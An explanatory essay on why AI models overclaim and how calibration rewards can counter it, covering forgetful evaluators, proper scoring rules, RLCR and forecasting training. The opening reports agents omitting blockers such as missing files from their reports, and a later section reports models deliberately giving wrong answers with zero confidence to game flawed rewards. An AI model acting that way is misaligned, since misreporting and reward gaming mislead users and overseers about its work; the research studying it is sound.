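Recent models often work as agents, carrying out long tasks and then reporting what they did. An agent can overclaim in its report by leaving something out. If it can't find a file it needs and delivers the result without mentioning this, the user will reasonably assume the work is complete.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports this problem in the company's newest models. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can evidently report obstacles when told to, so inability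 doesn't fully explain the omissions.

The cause is unknown. Raters who see only a finished report might prefer one that mentions no problems, much as they prefer answers without hedges. They can't penalise a report for omitting a missing file if they don't know the file was missing, so selective memory need not be involved. Automated grading could have the same effect if it rewards apparent completion and gives no credit for admitting a failure. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. His impression would point to automated grading rather than human raters, but it comes from using and reading about the model, not from testing how it was trained.

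To find the cause, OpenAI could train copies of the same model with different rewards and give them tasks with a missing file. One copy could learn from raters who see only the final report, another from raters who also see a log of what the agent did, and a third from an automated grader. If only the first copy became more likely to hide that the file was missing, the raters' limited view would be the likely cause. If the third did too, human memory and taste could not fully explain the behaviour.

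## Scoring rules applied to a record with missing errors

A developer could avoid the effect of raters' preference for confident wording by having a model state a probability with each answer and scoring that probability against the truth. Under the Brier score, exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score, provided that misses are recorded as reliably as hits. If misses are recorded less reliably, a speaker can score better by stating a higher probability than they believe, and the overstatement that scores best can be calculated with simple algebra.

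### How much exaggeration pays

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the speaker reports q. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2(q − p), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the honest report q = p has the lowest penalty.

Now suppose an evaluator remembers each hit with probability h and each miss with probability m, and ignores the rest. The expected penalty from remembered predictions is

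ph(1 − q)² + (1 − p)mq².

Its slope is zero when ph(1 − q) = (1 − p)mq, which makes the best report

q = ph / (ph + (1 − p)m).

The formula is simpler in odds: q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × h/m. The speaker does best by multiplying the honest odds by the recall ratio, h/m. With p = 0.7, h = 0.8 and m = 0.4, odds of 7 to 3 become 14 to 3, and the best report is about 0.82.

The table gives the best report for three recall ratios: roughly those of Walters and Fernbach's investors (1.2), the example (2) and the Edinburgh dream-diary readers (2.4).

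| True chance of being right | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 67% | 71% |
| 70% | 74% | 82% | 85% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 96% |

With a ratio of 2, the average penalty on the remembered predictions is 0.161 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.145 for an exaggerated report of 0.82. On the full record, the honest report does better, with a penalty of 0.210 against 0.225. Claiming certainty scores worse than either on the remembered predictions, with a penalty of 0.176. It becomes the best report only if the evaluator forgets every miss, and then it is best however little the speaker knows.

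If evaluators just count hits, a bold forecaster gains an advantage over a cautious one only when they forget confident misses more readily than hedged ones. If evaluators grade stated probabilities, they reward exaggeration even when they forget confident and hedged misses at the same rate.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives the same answer. Its penalty is −ln q for a hit and −ln(1 − q) for a miss, so the expected penalty from remembered predictions is

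−ph ln q − (1 − p)m ln(1 − q).

The slope is zero when ph/q = (1 − p)m/(1 − q), which gives the same q as before. The two rules agree because 82% of the remembered predictions are hits, and any strictly proper rule gives the best average score to a report equal to the hit rate in the record.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) set out the general theorem that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the best forecast proportional to the weight times the true probability. Here the weights are h and m. They also simulated a forecaster who deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast of a quantity that usually lies between −2 and 2. This forecaster's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for an ideal forecaster. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the biased forecaster's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

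### What the evaluator comes to believe

The same formula describes what a forgetful evaluator comes to believe about a speaker. *Selective-Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) models a person who repeatedly acts, sees an outcome and learns from whatever they remember. Each experience has a fixed chance of being remembered, which can depend on what happened but not on which other experiences the person recalls. The person applies Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising beliefs) as if the remembered experiences were the only ones. Their initial beliefs allow for the truth, so any lasting error comes from memory.

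Fudenberg and his co-authors prove that if the person's behavior settles down, their beliefs concentrate on whatever best fits the remembered record. A selective-memory equilibrium is a way of acting that is optimal given such beliefs. For an outcome that is either a hit or a miss, the best fit is the q that maximises

ph ln q + (1 − p)m ln(1 − q),

which is the logarithmic penalty with its sign reversed. An evaluator with the recall rates in the example will therefore come to believe that a speaker who is right 70% of the time is right 82% of the time. In Fudenberg and colleagues' own example, someone who passes an IQ test half the time remembers every pass but only 80% of the failures, and ends up believing that they pass five times out of nine.

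More experience doesn't correct the error, because the new memories have the same bias. Forgetting hits and misses at the same rate only slows learning. Someone who forgets 90% of each still arrives at the truth.

An evaluator who thinks the speaker is right 82% of the time will judge an honest "70%" to be underconfident and an exaggerated "82%" to be perfectly calibrated. Even an evaluator who wants calibration would then train the speaker to be overconfident.

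The conclusion also holds under several other assumptions. It holds for people who know that they forget but think they forget hits and misses equally. It also holds if people either remember an experience from the start or never remember it, which resembles an error that a user never noticed. People who remember every miss but give some of them too little weight reach the same kind of long-run belief, so a gambler who gives each loss half its proper weight does no better than one who forgets half the losses. Only people who fully understand their own bias can correct for it, and for them the action that is actually best is always an equilibrium.

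Convergence is less certain when actions affect what people learn. Fudenberg and colleagues prove convergence if the best-fitting belief is the same whatever the person does. This condition suits an evaluator who only listens, but it may not hold for one who checks fewer answers as trust grows. The theorems also describe the long run, as memories keep accumulating, whereas a real evaluator may recall only a few dozen answers. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) analyses persuaders who make some signals easier to recall than others. In its model, this always makes extreme beliefs in the persuader's favored direction more likely, though it can backfire in other respects. Advertising that keeps reminding users of a model's successes might work this way.

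### When confidence affects memory

So far h and m have been the same at every level of confidence, but the hypothesis is that evaluators forget confident misses more readily than hedged ones. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, provide a test that covers this case. They describe any reward for stated confidence c as a pair of functions, f(c) for right answers and g(c) for wrong ones. Honest confidence can be the best report at every level of knowledge only if

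f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c

for every c. With the Brier score and constant recall, the left side is −2h and the right side is −2m, so the condition fails unless evaluators remember hits and misses equally often. If recall changes with confidence, the slopes also include the effect of confidence on being remembered.

That effect can go in either direction, depending on how evaluators treat forgotten predictions. They might add up the penalties they remember, so that a forgotten prediction adds no penalty, or average the penalties over the remembered predictions. They might instead add up credit, with each prediction worth 1 minus its Brier penalty, so that a forgotten prediction adds no credit. If evaluators are equally likely to remember every prediction, all three methods favor the same report.

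The scoring rules differ sharply when recall varies with stated confidence. The table shows the best confidence to report, between 50% and 100%, for a speaker who is right 70% of the time, under two invented patterns of memory. In the first, evaluators remember 80% of hits, but their recall of misses falls steadily from 80% for predictions made with 50% confidence to 40% for those made with certainty. In the second, the chance that evaluators remember a prediction equals its stated confidence, whether it was right or wrong.

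| A forgotten prediction... | Confident misses fade | Bold claims stick |
|---|---|---|
| costs nothing | 100% | 50% |
| drops out of the average | 91% | 70% |
| earns nothing | 64% | 100% |

If evaluators tend to forget confident misses and score speakers by total penalties, a forgotten prediction adds no penalty, so a speaker does best to claim certainty and make misses easier to forget. If they score by total credit instead, a forgotten prediction adds no credit, and the speaker does best to be slightly underconfident. A miss at 64% confidence still earns 0.59 of a point, which the speaker loses if evaluators forget it. When evaluators remember bold claims better than cautious ones, these incentives reverse, with penalty totals favoring caution and credit totals favoring boldness.

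Adding up penalties seems to suit users who, much like the students who argued with an AI assistant, trust an assistant from the start and think less of it with each error they recall. Adding up credit suits an unknown pundit, who has no reputation until somebody remembers a correct prediction. A bias toward forgetting confident misses would then be more dangerous for a trusted assistant than for an unknown pundit, because the memorability of bold claims matters more for the pundit.

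### When only the better score counts

Evaluators can also reward exaggeration without forgetting anything. Suppose two forecasters know that an event has a 70% chance. The first says 70% and the second says 100%, and after the outcome the evaluator picks whichever forecast scored better. The second forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. With the recall rates from the example, the second forecaster wins 82% of the cases the evaluator remembers.

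A pick records which forecast scored better, but not by how much. The certain forecaster beats the honest one by 0.09 points after a hit and loses by 0.51 after a miss, yet each result counts as one pick. A reward model trained on these picks with the Bradley–Terry formula would rate the certain forecast higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Training on picks from only the remembered cases would raise this gap to 1.54. The increase is ln 2, the logarithm of the recall ratio. Most paid raters choose before they learn the outcome, so this applies mainly to feedback that people give afterward.

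Adding up scores over many questions helps correct overconfidence, but selective memory slows the correction. After ten independent questions of this kind, the forecaster who always claims certainty has the better total only with at least nine hits, which happens about 15% of the time. If the evaluator compares totals over ten remembered questions instead, that chance rises to about 45%.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. Such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, which makes them look overconfident even if their private beliefs are well calibrated. A client who knows about the exaggeration can correct for it. The paper also proposes joint scoring rules, based on sharing business between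 forecasters, to make cooperating more attractive than competing.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games. He modelled what rivals were likely to submit as well as who would win each game, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Language models could learn similar tactics from leaderboards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster facing many questions that depend on one evenly balanced election. If it assumed the same winner throughout, it would score very well half the time and very badly the other half, which would give it a much better chance of topping the leaderboard than calibrated forecasts would.

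Contests don't always reward bold forecasts, however. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead may do better to protect the lead by reporting probabilities closer to rivals' forecasts. If rivals say 50% on every question and the leader knows that the true chances are 90%, reporting about 70% can improve the leader's odds of winning. The paper proves that this incentive can persist however many questions the contest includes, contrary to a common belief that long contests make honest reporting the best strategy.

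Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best, and they propose a lottery instead. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n,

where a score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. A contestant's chance now depends on the size of the score, so honesty is optimal. In the example with two forecasters, the one who claims certainty wins 45.5% of the time instead of 70%. For several questions, the organiser can draw one at random and hold the lottery on that.

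The drawback is that a worse forecaster may win by luck. If the questions are independent, the organiser can hold a lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. But according to *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021), the number of questions this method needs to find a near-best forecaster grows slightly faster than the number of contestants. The paper's alternative, adapted from machine learning, needs far fewer questions but guarantees only approximate honesty.

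A lottery doesn't correct for forgetting either. If the recall ratio is 2 and the organiser scores only remembered predictions, a forecaster who says 82% still beats an honest rival slightly more than half the time.

Training on comparisons can damage a calibrated model even when the comparisons are truthful. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a small language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past a fragile object. On new layouts, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. The researchers then trained it with a judge that knew the actual outcome and picked whichever of two descriptions was closer to it.

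Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulated variations of a given push. More comparisons didn't help. Training on the same comparisons with a formula that accounted for the judge's rule kept the misplaced probability at or below 1.4 points. The misplaced probability mostly made the model overestimate the danger and reject safe pushes. The experiment shows that an honest judge with perfect information isn't enough to keep probabilities accurate, but it doesn't show that comparisons cause overconfidence.

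### Keeping the misses in the record

The most direct repair for selective memory is a complete log that the evaluator fixes before anyone knows the outcomes. It must list every question, the answer, the stated probability, and the date and rule for judging the answer. Someone must then follow up every entry, including the dull ones, and nobody may delete any. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard for testing forecasters, in which the evaluator asks about unresolved questions, waits, and scores the answers.

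Waiting for outcomes can take months or years, so researchers often test models on past events instead. This can reintroduce a gap in the record, because news reports cover events that happened far more often than events that were expected but didn't happen. Questions written from old news therefore contain too few non-events. A question's presence in the test can also reveal its answer. In 2021, nobody knew whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who sees that question in a 2025 test of resolved questions can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

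With a complete log, an evaluator can check calibration by grouping predictions by their stated probability and comparing each group with its outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends this, and also telling forecasters about it beforehand so that they have no reason to exaggerate. Selecting predictions by stated probability, such as examining only claims made with at least 90% confidence, doesn't bias the check as long as right and wrong claims are equally likely to enter the sample. But grouping can't correct the bias that comes from selecting by outcome. With a recall ratio of 2, meaning that hits are twice as likely to be remembered as misses, the 70% group would appear to be right 82% of the time.

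If the evaluator can't check every answer, they can choose which ones to check at random. Otherwise they may check confident answers less often because those seem less suspicious, as participants did when they had to pay to check an adviser. A random sample of 200 answers given with 70% confidence would measure their accuracy with a standard error of about three percentage points, enough to distinguish 70% from 82%. The evaluator must be able to determine whether each selected answer is correct, because skipping the hard ones would create a new gap in the record. The model must also be unable to tell which answers the evaluator will check.

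If answers have different chances of entering the record and the evaluator knows those chances, it can correct for them by dividing each answer's score by its chance. In the example, 100 predictions leave 56 remembered hits and 12 remembered misses. Counting each hit 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each miss 1/0.4 = 2.5 times recovers the original 70 hits and 30 misses. Honest reports then score best on average again, even if an answer's chance of entering the record depends on its stated confidence.

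Economists use the same method when a forecast influences which outcome anyone gets to see. A company that asks how two products would sell and launches only the more promising one never learns whether the other forecast was right. The solution comes from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues. According to the summary in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), the decision maker must commit to choosing at random, give every option some chance, and weight the scores by the inverse of those chances. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that a forecaster then has the same expected payoff as in separate markets that each reward honesty.

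If the company chooses at random, it must sometimes launch the product it expects to do worse. Checking a model's answers at random avoids this problem, because an audit doesn't require anyone to act on a bad answer.

Inverse weighting fails if any kind of answer has no chance of entering the record, because no weight can restore a miss that never appears. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) includes a similar safeguard. Its method chooses which prompts to show human judges as results come in, but always gives every relevant prompt some chance of being chosen. Very small chances also cause problems, since an answer with a 1% chance of being checked counts 100 times, and a single lucky guess can distort the result. The chances must also be accurate. If the evaluator in the example believed that misses had a 50% chance of being remembered, the corrected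 record would show 74% hits instead of 70%. Auditors who select answers by lottery know the chances exactly, but nobody knows them for human memory, so inverse weighting suits logged answers much better than users' recollections.

A count of the missing predictions can also expose exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues describe the censored likelihood score, a proper scoring rule for evaluators who care most about certain outcomes. Applied to memory, it would score a forgotten prediction using the probability of forgetting implied by the speaker's report. If the speaker were right 82% of the time, about 27% of predictions should go missing at the example's recall rates, but 32% do. The evaluator would need to know both recall rates and how many predictions the speaker made.

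None of these repairs removes other rewards for sounding sure. Lovén and colleagues prove that honest reporting is no longer the best strategy under a proper scoring rule if the speaker also gains from reporting high confidence, for instance because an overseer lets a confident agent act without asking permission. Suppose that an evaluator records every miss and applies the Brier penalty, but the model also receives a bonus of 0.2 times its stated confidence. Its best report is then 0.1 above the true probability, so a model that is right 70% of the time does best by claiming 80%.

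## Training with scoring rules: calibration rewards for language models

A model can learn to overclaim without a human judging its answers. When developers train it on mathematics or trivia, a program can compare each answer with an answer key and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A wrong guess then scores no worse than giving no answer, and the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so the model can claim certainty every time without losing reward.

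### Why guessing wins

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that right-or-wrong grading on benchmarks encourages guessing, and their argument applies to this reward too. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading.

The errors can start in pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, appear only once in the training text and follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked for these birthdays, but right-or-wrong grading rewards it for guessing a date.

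*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this explanation. It argues that a language model can't withhold an answer because it has to produce a next word, so incentives can change only the style of what it writes. But a model can withhold an answer by writing "I don't know", and OpenAI's models already differ greatly in how often they do. Overclaiming is also largely a matter of style, which the paper accepts that incentives can change.

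A narrower criticism is that the theory names two causes, ignorance and the reward for not abstaining, without separating them by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a preregistered design for separating them by comparing questions about obscure things that exist with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

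Kalai and colleagues also tested how grading affects a simple safeguard against errors. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The table shows the share of right answers under ordinary grading, then the average score when the question included a notice that abstaining would earn half a point. The average score is rescaled so that a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a mistake −1.

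| Model | Right answers, without and with the safeguard | Score with announced rule, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 0.14, 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would discard the safeguard for all four models, although it reduced errors in every case. With a one-point penalty for mistakes, the safeguard improved every model's score. With a penalty of three or nine points, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They were overconfident even when the question stated the penalty. Better tests can reveal this overconfidence, but developers still have to train models to correct it.

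### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed a small change to the reward, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier penalty. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one given with the same confidence costs 0.81.

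The Brier penalty is lowest on average, at p(1 − p), when the model reports its true chance p of being right. An honest model therefore earns an average of

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The calibration penalty needn't make the model worse at answering. With honest confidence, the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.49 on average, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09. Claiming certainty about the 70% answer would get only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. Deliberately giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with zero confidence, gets 0.

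### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a test in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, but left out one of the two essential paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and finally a confidence level.

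The researchers compared RLCR with the original model, with ordinary right-or-wrong training and with several ways of adding confidence estimates after training. For one of these add-on methods, they trained a second model of the same size to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The new tasks were six tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense that were not used in training.

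| Model | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration error | New tasks: right answers | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Right-or-wrong training apparently produced a model that reported near-certainty in every answer. It got 37% of HotpotQA answers wrong, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, exactly what a model would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. On the new tasks, all three figures were about 0.46. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, which it did on the new tasks, where accuracy barely changed. On HotpotQA, it lowered the calibration error because the model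 got many more answers right.

RLCR's low calibration error on HotpotQA (0.03) doesn't by itself show that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that is right 62% of the time could achieve perfect calibration by saying "62%" after every answer. That would give a Brier score of about 0.24, and RLCR's was slightly better at 0.21. Its discrimination score was 0.69, where 0.50 is no better than chance. With RLCR, the model learned roughly how often it was wrong and, to a lesser extent, which answers to doubt.

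The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, while prompting the ordinary model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. This comparison is slightly unfair to the ordinary model, which had never practised stating a confidence. But practice alone doesn't seem to help. Tan and colleagues trained models to state a confidence while rewarding only correctness, and these tended to be the most overconfident of those they compared.

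When Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, RLCR again nearly matched ordinary training for accuracy on mathematics (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On new tasks it lost 1.6 percentage points of accuracy and cut calibration error from 0.49 to 0.25, which is still large. The HotpotQA-trained model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question on different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

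Besides informing readers, calibrated confidence can help developers combine a model's answers when it answers the same question several times. They can weight each answer's vote by its stated confidence. With RLCR, this gave more right answers than an unweighted vote.

### Wrong on purpose

A developer can't replace the Brier penalty with just any proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but if its penalty is subtracted from correctness, an honest model earns

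p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. At p = 0.3 this is 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25 = −0.31. A model that writes an answer it knows to be wrong and gives it almost no confidence earns about 0, which is better. The trick works because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A right answer given with 1% confidence earns 1 − 4.6 = −3.6, far less than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so the reward for a right answer always covers it.

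Doubling the Brier penalty reopens the loophole, because the honest model's expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. With the logarithmic penalty, the expected reward is negative when p is below about 0.65. In July 2026, Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit such rewards in practice. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, answered correctly after training on a version of HotpotQA with some of the sources removed.

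| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Consistent with the theory, the double penalty removed about a sixth of the right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where the model's chance of being right was more often below the threshold. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination for the same reason.

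Models don't always learn to exploit the loophole. The double penalty barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another, so a developer can't conclude from one successful test that a reward is safe. In theory, scaling the logarithmic penalty down by a factor of about 5.3 and forbidding confidences below about 0.5% closes the loophole. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the scaled-down penalty caused no such loss of accuracy, even without the limit on confidence.

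A strictly proper reward is highest on average when a model reports its true chance of being right, but it can still leave the model overconfident if exaggeration lowers the reward very little. Under the RLCR reward, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.09 on average by reporting 100% confidence. Tan and colleagues designed another strictly proper reward, Overconfidence-1000, under which the same exaggeration lowers the average reward by less than 0.01. On mathematics problems, a model trained with Overconfidence-1000 was only slightly less overconfident than one trained on correctness alone, while a model trained with the RLCR reward was well calibrated.

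### Thresholds and doubtful reasoning

Kalai and colleagues proposed that test questions state the penalty for mistakes, which also suggests a training method. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training question, they picked a random threshold, told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded it, and set the penalty to match. The method didn't work. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

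They then asked the model to state a confidence q and averaged the reward over every threshold a user might choose. An answer counts if q is above the threshold and becomes an abstention if q is below it. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Since 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)², this is the RLCR reward. Using the Brier penalty therefore amounts to assuming that users' tolerance for error is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

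Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model abstained below a confidence threshold, averaged over thresholds. On a difficult mathematics test, the improvement was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, abstaining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with itself, so the larger improvement does not mean the small model was better at mathematics. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers.

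*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) has the model report its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, the model is penalized for any gap between the two. If the answer is wrong, it is penalized for having trusted the reasoning. This is meant to keep the model from being sure of an answer it reached through doubtful reasoning. Lee and Lee also compare the main methods on six tasks outside the mathematics training.

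| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: right answers | Qwen2.5-7B: calibration error | Qwen3-8B: right answers | Qwen3-8B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 47.6% | 0.50 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 47.0% | 0.22 | 51.4% | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

All three calibration methods greatly reduced overconfidence, and RL-ARC reduced it most. But under RL-ARC, a model no longer earns the most reward by stating its actual confidence. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1 and the model could choose both numbers freely, the best confidence to state for an answer with probability p of being right would be p/(1 + p(1 − p)), or 58% when p is 70%. Smaller weights distort the stated confidence less. Some of RL-ARC's advantage may come from this push toward caution, which helps as long as models are still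 overconfident on unfamiliar tasks.

Lee and Lee also found that calibration training can reduce accuracy more than Damani and colleagues' results suggest. On familiar mathematics, a version of Llama 8B got 59.5% right after ordinary training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC. In theory, the RLCR reward favors the answer most likely to be correct, but a small model that has to learn accuracy and calibration at once may still learn each less well.

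### Forecasting real events

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem immediately, but a forecast gets only one outcome, and chance affects it. GRPO, the training method behind RLCR, has the model attempt each question many times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. The usual version then divides the difference by the spread of those rewards, a detail that becomes important with forecasts.

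Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 70%. The Brier penalty favors the slightly higher forecasts if the event happens, with a pull of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the slightly lower ones if it doesn't, with a pull of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The average pull is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 0, so the forecasts stay near 70%. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes both pulls equally strong. Training then pushes the forecasts up 70% of the time and down 30% of the time, so they drift toward certainty. The model becomes overconfident even though the scoring rule is proper, because the division preserves the direction of each pull but removes the difference in size.

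In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a language model to forecast real events and left out the division. Damani and colleagues followed them, suggesting that this might help when a model's confidence is badly wrong. Tan and colleagues also left it out.

### When the answer key is missing or wrong

All these methods depend on knowing which answers are right. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because a program can mark those almost perfectly. A model that was right 70% of the time would learn to give its confidence as 63% if a strict program rejected one in ten of its right answers, and as 80% if a lenient grader accepted a third of its wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues note that language models acting as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. However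 carefully the developer chooses the scoring rule, a grader that overlooks errors has much the same effect as an evaluator who forgets them.

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so developers have to hope that calibration learned on trivia and mathematics carries over to tasks like career advice. Results on new tasks are encouraging, but those tasks also had definite answers.

### From one number to a long answer

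A single confidence level is not very informative about a long answer. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Reporting 35% confidence in the whole answer would be honest, but it would make the reader distrust nine or so correct claims without identifying the wrong one.

Wu and colleagues extended their method to individual claims. The model writes its solution in steps, and the interface highlights those with low confidence. The steps had no correctness labels, so training relied on whether the final answer was correct. This is only a rough guide, since one bad step among many good ones can make a solution fail. On the difficult mathematics test, highlighting gave an improvement of 0.183, which was more than the 0.019 for Gemini-2.5-Pro but much less than the 0.806 from abstaining on whole answers.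 Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 approach that attaches a confidence to each sentence and rewards that confidence with a logarithmic score after a judge checks the facts.

Sometimes a model is uncertain between several complete answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained models to list three diagnoses for a patient, each with its own confidence (for example, tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%). For questions with only one right answer, the rules required the confidences to add up to no more than 100%, which addresses the contradictions that remained under RLCR. The lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by an RLCR model (0.77 on average against 0.65), but the first diagnosis was right less often (43% against 55%).

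A model's wording can also convey a different level of confidence from the number it states. A model could attach "60%" to its answer and still write "The museum opened in 1911" without a hedge. The RLCR reward does not score that sentence, though the sentence may be all that the user reads. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *ConfTuner* that training on percentages carries over to words. They trained models with a Brier-type penalty to state percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead. The models still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than models trained by rival methods, and only slightly worse than they did with percentages. However, choosing one of three labels on request is easier than hedging the right clause in a paragraph.

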